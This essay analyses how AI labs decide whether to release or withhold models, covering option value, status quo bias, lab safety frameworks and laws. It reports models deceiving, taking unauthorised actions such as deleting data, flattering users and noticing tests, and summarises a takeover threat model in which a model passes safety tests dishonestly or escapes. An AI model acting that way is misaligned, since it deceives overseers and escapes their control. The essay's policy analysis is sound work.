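Outsiders mostly learn that a model was cancelled when the lab announces the decision or an employee tells a journalist. GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release within weeks, so its absence might have prompted questions. A lab that drops a model before anyone outside has heard of it can keep the cancellation secret.

This selection could create a false pattern. Suppose labs hold back 20 models, ten soon after an incident and ten at quieter times, so that incidents make no difference. Labs announce six of the ten holds that follow an incident, because the public then wants to know what they are doing about safety, but only one of the other ten. The public would know of seven holds, six of which followed an incident, and would naturally conclude that incidents cause holds.

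Near-cancellations are even less visible. If a committee spends hours deciding whether to cancel a model and then approves it, the launch looks like any other. These close decisions are also the ones that framing is most likely to change.

Large datasets of releases solve part of this problem. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, has assembled one of 375 releases. Researchers can use it to study ordinary launches as well as famous ones. If the release dates are accurate, they could test whether labs tend to launch soon after a rival does, which would be evidence for competition.

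A dataset of 375 releases can't show how often labs decide against releasing a model. If labs had also cancelled five models, they would have held back about 1% of the total, and if they had cancelled 100, about 21%. The dataset would be the same in both cases. Release records also don't show which options each lab rejected. A lab might restrict access to a model because its safety team argued against a full launch, or because its product team argued against cancelling the launch.

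### Records that could separate framing from incentives

Labs probably already have most of the documents that would help:

- **Option lists and memos**, with their drafts. For GPT-6.1 Astra these would show whether anyone described keeping GPT-6 Astra as an option in its own right, and whether the wording changed after the test results came in.
- **The launch procedure as it stood on the day.** This would show whether silence led to a launch or a delay.
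- **Reviewers' separate opinions**, written before they met or saw a recommendation. A change of mind after the meeting could come from framing, rank or new information, so the lab would need to keep the reasons too.
- **Forecasts of revenue and rivals' launches**, and notes of any contact with officials. These would show how strong the outside pressures were at the time, so that nobody has to guess them from the decision.
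- **Test results for every candidate model**, including those that the lab cancelled and those that it only just approved.

With enough such records, a researcher could compare candidates that had similar test results and commercial value but different defaults. If the lab released more candidates when release was the default, framing would be the likely cause. If releases followed the revenue forecasts regardless of the default, incentives would explain more than framing.

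The comparison would still have a weakness, because managers may make release the default for models they already trust. A change in procedure that applied to every model from a set date would be better evidence, if no incident or rival launch had prompted it. Such a change would have been hard to find in the second half of 2026, when incidents were frequent and labs were rewriting their rules in response.

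OpenAI could answer a narrower question with much less evidence. If it published both models' scores for deception and unauthorised action, on the same versions of the tests, outsiders could see whether GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly better than GPT-6.1 Astra or whether the company had accepted a level of misbehaviour in November that it had refused in September.

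## Is keeping the current model the safer choice?

Keeping the current model is not always the safer choice. The current model may behave worse than the candidate, users may miss out on something valuable, and the lab's own staff may keep using the candidate internally. The case for waiting is stronger when nobody can undo a release, and when the lab will use the extra time to learn something.

### When the current model behaves worse

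Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on computer tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol caused outcomes the user had not wanted 22.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. On those figures, keeping the old model meant about nine times as many unwanted outcomes on such tasks.

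Both figures come from a research set-up without the protections that users normally have. One of these is Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands and can block them. Another is a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask for the user's approval, for example before buying something. OpenAI tested the effect of that policy in simulated workplaces and published the results in the system card:

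| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Computer tasks, no extra protection | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Computer tasks, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Workplace tasks, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Workplace tasks, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Adding Auto-review to GPT-5.6 Sol achieved about 90% of the improvement that came from switching to GPT-6 Astra without Auto-review, and adding the confirmation policy achieved about 70%. A lab can therefore keep its current model and make it safer by strengthening the safeguards around it. But the fair comparison is between the two models with the best safeguards available for each. With those safeguards, GPT-6 Astra still caused less than half as many unwanted outcomes as GPT-5.6 Sol.

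OpenAI also tried to estimate the difference in ordinary work. It had both models carry out, in a simulation, the next step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra. That is about half as many, but only about seven fewer per 10,000 tasks.

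GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model did so, the reduction was slightly larger. This is mildly reassuring, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was safer in other ways because it was much worse at hacking and its written reasoning was easier to monitor. Seven fewer incidents per 10,000 tasks would not justify switching to the new model if it greatly increased the chance of one very damaging cyberattack. OpenAI judged that its safeguards kept that chance low enough. Each model was safer for a different kind of harm, so calling the existing one the cautious option could not settle which to deploy.

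### What other people lose

Withholding a better model also has downsides for users. In OpenAI's simulations of long computer tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher. It also made fewer factual errors on questions that earlier models had gotten wrong. A user who follows bad medical advice from the current model suffers harm even though the lab took no new action.

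Mussington (2026) argues in *The Deferral Trap*, a paper for a think tank that works on protecting critical infrastructure, that putting off the use of AI is risky because attackers don't wait. Hackers linked to foreign states have already broken into American infrastructure and communications networks, and AI is making it quicker to find and exploit software flaws. Mussington says organisations that delay tend to assume a "stable baseline", in which they can keep their options open and lose nothing by waiting.

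SC Media's *The deferral trap*, an article based on the paper, describes three ways delay adds to the risk: attackers' abilities pull further ahead of defenders', staff don't gain the experience they would need to supervise AI well, and organisations that stay out have less say in the standards others are writing. The proposed remedy is "governed adoption", where organisations adopt AI quickly but require human judgement before anything consequential happens, and keep records that an independent auditor can check.

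This argument is about organisations that use AI, and it applies less well to labs that release it. A power company that adopts an AI tool strengthens its own defences, but a lab that releases the same tool to everyone may strengthen attackers too. Mussington's reasoning therefore supports a general launch less than a gated release to defenders, which Anthropic chose for Claude Mythos Preview. The argument also depends on what attackers already have. Withholding the best model does not put defenders behind if no rival model is as good, but if a rival is about to release something similar, delay takes away time that defenders could have used to fix flaws.

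Mussington's point about the baseline does apply here. A current model can become more dangerous without changing, because people discover new jailbreaks and connect it to more powerful tools. If a committee enters the model's risk as zero, or copies the figure from the last review, it will make keeping the model look safer than it is.

### Models that staff use before the public

A lab that cancels a launch may still let its researchers use the candidate model, and let the model write code or run experiments with little supervision. Users see no change, but this internal use can cause harm. Suppose it adds 4 units of expected harm and public use would add another 6. Cancelling the launch would leave the 4 units from internal use. Someone has to decide whether internal use is worth that risk, but a decision not to launch can give the impression that the lab has already dealt with that question.

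OpenAI treated internal use of GPT-6 Astra as a separate decision from release, at least by the time of its launch. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for internal use of a model this capable. The company encrypted the model's files and monitored everything it did with tools. New versions had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI adopted many of these controls after the Hugging Face break-in, so it had run earlier models internally under weaker controls.

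The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) makes the fullest case that withholding models can backfire. The author is mainly worried about two catastrophes, a takeover by an AI with goals that nobody intended, and a small group using AI to seize extreme power. The argument runs as follows:

1. A lab deploys a new model internally, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The internal model can influence the successor's goals, so if its own goals are bad, the successor's may be too.
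3. By the time anybody considers releasing a successor capable of taking over, it may be able to pass safety tests dishonestly, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, or escape.
4. Safety efforts should therefore concentrate on development and internal use, before that successor exists.

Delaying only the public release does nothing about the first three steps, and it widens the gap between what the lab has and what everyone else knows about. Governments and outside researchers then have less time to understand the technology, and power becomes more concentrated. The author thinks sharing a model with selected partners misses most of the benefits of a public release. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and four months later the public still could not use it. The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after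 training.

The essay includes several objections to its argument. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, since criminals get the model later. Public release also lets rival labs use the model for their research or train their own models on its answers, which the author considers perhaps the biggest drawback. And a public delay might be a useful first step towards slowing development. The author still recommends against delaying public deployment unless the lab also slows development and internal use. Anthropic's delay to its next training run, announced in November, is closer to that recommendation than withholding a finished model would be.

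One reader replied that the obvious implication is to delay development and internal deployment. Another questioned the focus on public deployment and guessed that a takeover by a model still inside the lab was much more likely. If that reader is right, delaying public release prevents even less of the danger than the essay suggests, but releasing the model doesn't prevent much of it either.

The argument is weaker for everyday faults. If a model flatters users or lies to them about its work, withholding it protects those users, whatever happens inside the lab. The essay also assumes that release narrows the gap, but it does so only briefly if the lab starts using a better model internally the next day.

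### Releases that nobody can undo

The case for caution is strongest when a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model or retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. When OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025, Sam Altman wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025).

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), on the two models it eventually released, describes the kind of testing that a permanent release calls for. OpenAI imitated an attacker by retraining the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the High level of capability. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other open models and found that, on most of the tests, at least one of those models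 already scored about as well.

OpenAI used its own advanced training methods for the simulated attack, and few attackers could match those in 2025. But attackers can keep published weights indefinitely, and their methods will improve. OpenAI had to anticipate those methods before the launch, because it could not respond to them later by adding a safeguard or withdrawing the model, as it could with a model that ran only on its own computers.

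Withholding weights also has drawbacks. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that people will depend on a few companies for an essential technology. Outsiders can inspect an open model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own field and use it without sending private data to the developer. The commentary therefore recommends allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is good evidence of a risk that measures with fewer drawbacks can't reduce. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold a model.

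The commentary also concedes that dangerous open models may be impossible to withdraw, which makes its default harder to defend. A lab that wrongly withholds its weights can publish them a month later, but it can't take them back once they are published. This difference matters less if the delay becomes indefinite, so a lab that delays for this reason should say what it hopes to learn and by when.

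A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it may not be able to reverse all of the model's effects. OpenAI removed the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not take back advice that people had already followed. A lab also cannot recall data that an agent has leaked or answers that a rival has used to train a model.

### What is waiting worth?

Economists have studied a similar problem since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered when to develop a wilderness. Once a developer has built on the land, nobody can restore it, but if the land stays wild, people can learn more about its value and decide later. This chance to learn adds to the value of preserving the land. Economists call the added value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an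 irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a related argument about business investment in a 1994 book. A company that builds a factory gives up the option of building it later, when it would know more about demand. Postponing a project can therefore be right even if its expected return is positive. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas are related.

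A release decision with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a candidate model would bring a benefit of 10, with a 6% chance of a hidden fault that would cost 200. Shipping it now is worth:

10 – 0.06 × 200 = –2

Keeping the current model scores 0, so in a straight choice between the two, the lab should keep it. Now suppose the lab can wait six weeks, at a cost of 1 in lost benefits, and run a test that catches 80% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. There is a 4.8% chance that the test finds a fault and the lab keeps the current model for good. Otherwise, with a probability of 95.2%, the lab ships the candidate. The remaining chance that it ships a faulty model is 1.2%. Waiting is worth:

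0.952 × 10 – 0.012 × 200 – 1 ≈ 6.1

So far, the current model has done no harm. Suppose the lab then discovers that it has a fault of its own, which the candidate doesn't share and which will cost 3 over the period, including 0.5 in the first six weeks. Keeping it is now worth –3. If the lab waits, it bears the first 0.5 in any case, and it bears the other 2.5 only if the candidate fails the test:

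6.12 – 0.5 – 0.048 × 2.5 = 5.5

| Option | Current model does no harm | Current model costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship now | –2 | –2 |
| Keep the current model | 0 | –3 |
| Wait six weeks and test | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In the first column, asking "ship or don't ship?" leads to the better of those two options but leaves out the best option, which is to wait. Waiting gives the lab most of the candidate's benefit and removes most of the risk. In the second column, the answer to the same question is reversed, even though the candidate is the same. A lab that forgot to count the current model's faults would keep the worse model.

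Waiting scores highest in both columns because the test can catch faults. If the lab waited six weeks, learned nothing and then shipped, it would score –3 in the first column, which is worse than shipping at once. In that column, waiting beats keeping the current model only if the test catches at least 26% of faults. False alarms matter less in this example, since waiting would still score about 4.2 if the test also rejected one in five sound models.

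The example also illustrates Dixit and Pindyck's point. If the chance of a fault were 4% instead of 6%, shipping now would be worth 2, which is better than keeping a harmless current model. A committee that asked only whether the launch had a positive expected value would approve it. But waiting would be worth about 7.1, so launching immediately would give up about 5.

These results depend on how reversible the release is. Suppose the lab could withdraw a faulty model so quickly that it did only 10 units of harm and brought no benefit. With the original 6% risk, shipping now would be worth 0.94 × 10 – 0.06 × 10 = 8.8. Waiting would be worth 0.94 × 10 – 0.012 × 10 – 1 ≈ 8.3, so the lab should ship. Six weeks of testing makes up for the 1 unit lost by waiting only if a faulty model would do more than about 21 units of harm before the lab could stop it. The harm from published weights or irreversible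 actions by agents can easily exceed that threshold, though the harm from a clumsy writing style probably won't.

For waiting to help, the lab must also be able to learn without releasing the model. According to Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which the information arrives whether or not anybody develops the land. But some faults in AI models become clear only after many people have used the model for weeks. Another six weeks of internal tests may reveal little about those faults. The lab may learn more from a small trial, which would expose fewer people to harm than a full release. A trial can mislead too. The A/B test of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o measured what users liked, so it made a sycophantic model look good.

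### Would the lab switch back?

A committee that has compared the options may still favour the current model because of status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity should ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If both changes seem bad, they need to explain why the present level is best. If they have no good explanation, bias is a likely cause.

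Bostrom and Ord were writing about human intelligence. Many people who object to safely raising it would also object to lowering it, but it would be quite a coincidence if today's level were ideal. In a second version, the Double Reversal Test, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back to restore the old level. They conclude that if the higher level is worth keeping, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been worthwhile without the poison.

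The closest equivalent for a release decision is to imagine that the candidate is already in service and ask whether the lab would replace it with the current model. If the lab favours whichever model is in service by the amount assumed earlier, it will launch the candidate only if the risk is below 2.5%. Once the candidate is in service, the lab will switch back only if the risk is above 7.5%, so at a risk of 4% it keeps whichever model it already has.

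OpenAI could have asked whether GPT-6.1 Astra's deception and unauthorised actions would have been bad enough to bring back GPT-6 Astra if the newer model had already been in ChatGPT. If so, cancelling the launch was consistent. If OpenAI would instead have kept GPT-6.1 Astra in place and tried to repair it, the company either had a good reason to treat the two situations differently or was favouring the model it already had.

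There may well be a good reason to keep the current model, since switching is disruptive in either direction and there is evidence of how the current model performs in real use. Bostrom and Ord accept transition costs as a possible defence of the status quo, and mention the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system. To allow for the difference in evidence, reviewers have to imagine that the candidate is already in service but that they know only its test results. If the model's weights would be published, it hardly makes sense to ask whether the lab would switch back, because it could not, and that is itself a reason for more caution before the launch.

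The original test also suits small increases or decreases in a single quantity, whereas a new model changes many things at once. Bostrom and Ord note that their test gives a less definite answer for large changes. Reviewers can still apply it to one trait at a time. A reviewer who worries that a candidate is too persistent could ask whether users would be better off with a model less persistent than the current one. A reviewer who answers yes is being consistent and passes the test.

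A firm "no, we wouldn't switch back" is not enough to justify a launch, because the question compares only two options. In the second column of the table, a lab already running the candidate would be right not to return to the faulty current model, but a lab that had not yet launched the candidate should still spend six weeks testing it first.

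## What happens under today's rules if nobody decides?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, somebody must approve a model with dangerous capabilities before the public can use it, so on paper the model stays unreleased if nobody decides. The labs' rules are much looser for models without such capabilities, and they seldom specify what should happen when tests are inconclusive. US laws on AI releases mostly require companies to publish information. In Europe, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must judge a model's risks acceptable before they release it, but they make that judgement themselves.

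### Who can approve a launch, and who can stop one?

The answers below come from three safety frameworks, which are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect since July 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). OpenAI's answers may change, because the company was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

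| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve a release? | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Who may stop it? | The same leaders, or the board's Safety and Security Committee | The same two people; in one case also the board and an outside trust | The same function |
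| What evidence do they need? | For a High or Critical model, safeguards that sufficiently reduce severe risks | A risk analysis, and reasons why the benefits justify the risks | For a model at a listed danger level, an acceptable remaining risk; at critical levels, also a safety case |
| What if the evidence is inconclusive? | A High model waits until leaders accept its safeguards | No general rule | A model at a listed level waits until the function accepts the risk |

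OpenAI's advisory group can't block a launch by failing to give advice, because the leaders may decide without it. The board committee is more powerful. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, and the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that October confirmed that the committee can halt one. But if the committee does nothing after the leaders approve a model, the launch goes ahead.

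Anthropic's board is in much the same position. It receives each risk report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have approved it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors, receives it then too. But if a decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from rivals' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report, so either can stop the plan by doing nothing.

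Outside reviewers can't stop an Anthropic release. The company is required to use them only for its most capable models, when it has removed important information from the public report, or when the trust asks for a review. They then have 30 days to comment, by which time the model may already be in use.

Google DeepMind's rules are the vaguest about who decides. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum approves model releases, but the framework itself mentions only legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". A newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the governance section "thin". An outsider can't tell from the framework whether a safety reviewer who objects can stop a launch or only pass the objection to someone more senior.

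### Doubts about safeguards and doubts about danger

If reviewers agree that a model is dangerous but can't tell whether its safeguards work, the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks favour waiting, because both require a positive finding of safety before release. But the people who approve the model decide what counts as "sufficiently" safe or "acceptable", so a determined executive could get it released by lowering the standard.

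The labs' rules offer less protection when reviewers can't tell whether the model is dangerous. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model is automatically considered to pose an acceptable risk if the company's assessment indicates that it has reached none of the listed levels. To avoid missing a model that reaches one, the company sets lower "alert thresholds" that should warn it early.

Passing an alert threshold doesn't automatically stop a model's release. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks and that later versions might reach the critical level within months. It sped up work on safeguards and kept the model available. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls it "chilling" that Google alone chose the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond. The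 paper argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set such limits, as independent bodies do for food and medicines.

For one danger, Google DeepMind has since set a threshold that requires further risk assessment when reviewers are unsure. A model reaches the level for "stealth and situational awareness" if it can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" a serious loss of human control.

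Routine updates get less scrutiny. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment only if a new version has meaningfully better capabilities and those capabilities could undermine its reasons for accepting the earlier version. Otherwise the earlier acceptance carries over. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with every release, and adds a separate analysis when it launches a significantly more capable model.

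The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have passed under all three policies, because they deal with severe or catastrophic harm, such as biological weapons, and the update's main fault was flattery. A lab could follow its safety framework fully and still have no written rule about what happens when testers find a model's behaviour slightly off.

### Claude Opus 4: when Anthropic couldn't rule out a danger

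In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed the danger threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. The company could not make that case for Opus 4, so it applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution.

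One of its experiments shows how unclear the evidence was. Small groups of people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that an improvement of up to 2.8 times was acceptable, while 5 times would add significant risk. But it reported both averages as plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the improvement could have been as small as 1.3 times (50 / 38) or as large as 6.3 times (76 / 12).

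The ASL-3 safeguards included filters to block dangerous conversations and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to use the weaker safeguards, so the inconclusive evidence favored the stronger ones. This is the clearest public case of a safety framework's wording affecting what a lab did.

But it did not keep the current model in place. Anthropic released Opus 4 on the day it announced the safeguards. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT agent. It treated the model as High risk in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and launched it with extra safeguards.

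An example with invented numbers shows why labs might choose this response so readily. Suppose a model brings a benefit of 10 and, if it is dangerous, causes harm of 50. Safeguards cost 1 and cut that harm to 10. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the options are worth:

- Release without safeguards: 10 – 50*p*
- Release with safeguards: 9 – 10*p*
- Keep the current model: 0

Releasing with safeguards is best whenever *p* is between 2.5% and 90%. A lab with good safeguards ready can therefore use them in almost any case of doubt. We can't tell from the Opus 4 decision what Anthropic would have done if it had been just as unsure about the danger but had no safeguards ready.

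Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in what appears to be the version then in force, allowed the company to reduce the risk by other means if it could not apply the ASL-3 safeguards immediately. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the model. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal the model and that misuse by large numbers of ordinary users was the bigger worry. That may be right, but the timing makes it harder to treat the standard as a limit set in advance.

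By February 2026 the company had a similar problem with another threshold, for models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which the policy required only for models over the threshold.

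### The promise to pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general commitment.

Anthropic argued that total risk depends on every developer, so if one lab paused while less careful ones carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would be less able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates the steps it plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations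 if other developers don't.

The policy still contains two promises to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
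- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Uncertainty about rivals can therefore mean that neither promise applies. Suppose four competitors are building such models, and Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one's precautions. If those chances are independent, it has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting the evidence it needs about all four. These promises leave Anthropic free to continue when it lacks evidence about other companies' models, whereas in 2025 a lack of evidence about its own model obliged it to do more.

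Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is a statement of intent, and it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken it.

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to Anthropic's move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one, calling the change "massive". The commenter argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other labs, it could have written that in the original policy. This is a strong objection, because employees and the public may have trusted the company partly because of that promise.

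The new policy has advantages. Anthropic must now explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, and must acknowledge a large risk even when rivals' models make its own contribution look small. The old promise to pause was also worth less than it appeared if managers expected to abandon it under pressure. But an employee who thinks the safeguards are inadequate can no longer point to a written duty to pause, which could have settled the argument, and has to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that a pause is worthwhile.

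### What the law requires

GovAI notes that company frameworks like these served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Only the European rules include a general power to take a model off the market.

| Rule | Can a public body block a release? | What if nobody decides? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, though it need not approve releases in advance | A company that signed the code must not release |
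| California's SB 53 | No, but the state can seek fines | The company may release once it has published its report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No, but the state can seek fines | The company may release |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | The company may release |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest of these to barring release when nobody decides. Companies that sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin to allow for uncertain tests. They may go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models) are acceptable. If nobody has determined this, the company must hold the model back or restrict it.

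OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding on all four companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models. It can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch. It sends in a report on the model, normally by the launch date, and the launch can go ahead even if no official reads it.

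California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers that break their own framework face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The strictest rules apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

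This can turn a lab's voluntary stopping rule into a legal duty, but also gives the lab a reason to avoid strict rules. The legally binding document may also not be the lab's best-known one. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework, which includes a section on deciding whether systemic risk is acceptable. Someone who wants to know what a lab has legally promised needs to read these as well.

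New York nearly banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, and it would have given the state grounds to challenge a release, though it would not have required prior approval. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Under the amended law, developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027.

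### Federal review before release

The US government reviews some models before release, but labs don't have to take part. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a wider voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners".

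The 30 days are a maximum. If officials haven't reached a conclusion by then, the order does not prevent the developer from going ahead, and it explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part could become close to compulsory in practice, because a lab that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite scrutiny on national security grounds. Outsiders also can't check what the review involves. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government planned to show the details only to selected companies.

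The US government also has other powers. In June, according to Forlini, it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. It blocked access to these frontier models under trade rules, not through a procedure for deciding whether models are safe to release.

A later agreement did not change those powers. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems the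 others find. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

### Have the labs' own rules stopped a launch?

There is little public evidence that committees with the power to halt a release have used it. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee that has never halted a release may still have influenced managers who expected it to object, but outsiders could not distinguish it from a committee that would approve anything.

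OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best candidate for a release delayed by a company's own safety rules. The Preparedness Framework's rule on Critical models may well have caused the delay, but so might the recent Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, because the company's stated reasons fell outside the categories the framework tracks. OpenAI seems to have applied another standard, perhaps the one it promised after the GPT-4o update.

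Anthropic's current pause on general releases doesn't come from its published policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic paused alone nine months after declining to promise that it would. This suggests that a lab can hold back without a rule requiring it, at least when its leaders want to.

Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time, but on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current. Changing that policy requires the board's approval and a public record of the changes. The policy does not set the same conditions for ending the pause.

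## Which procedures let the no-change option win?

Two procedures have worked well in experiments on failing products: having someone outside the project set a stopping rule in advance, and having someone new make the final decision. Support for other remedies, such as safety cases and vetoes, comes more from theory or from experience in other industries. All of these procedures can fail, often because the people they are meant to restrain find ways around them.

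### Putting the option on the list

US federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project and compare it with alternatives before they approve it. One alternative is "no action", which usually means the agency refuses the permit or builds nothing. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations that required agencies to consider this option. It withdrew them in April 2025, but the underlying law, the National Environmental Policy Act, still applies. Congress amended that law in 2023 to mention the no-action alternative.

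The amended act requires agencies to analyse the negative environmental effects of not going ahead "in the case of a no action alternative". This wording seems to imply that agencies will consider that option but doesn't plainly require them to, and it covers only the option's drawbacks. The act also requires agencies to consider alternatives that meet the proposal's "purpose and need". If the purpose is to build a road to a mine, having no road fails by definition. A lab would make the same mistake if a memo gave a meeting's purpose as "shipping our improved model". If the purpose were to give users the better model for the next two months, either the current model or the new one could win.

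The no-action option does sometimes win. In June 2024 the Bureau of Land Management chose it over a 211-mile road to a mining district in Alaska, which the bureau had approved four years earlier under a different president. In October 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to grant the permits. The outcome seems to have depended more on who was president than on whether the study included a no-action option.

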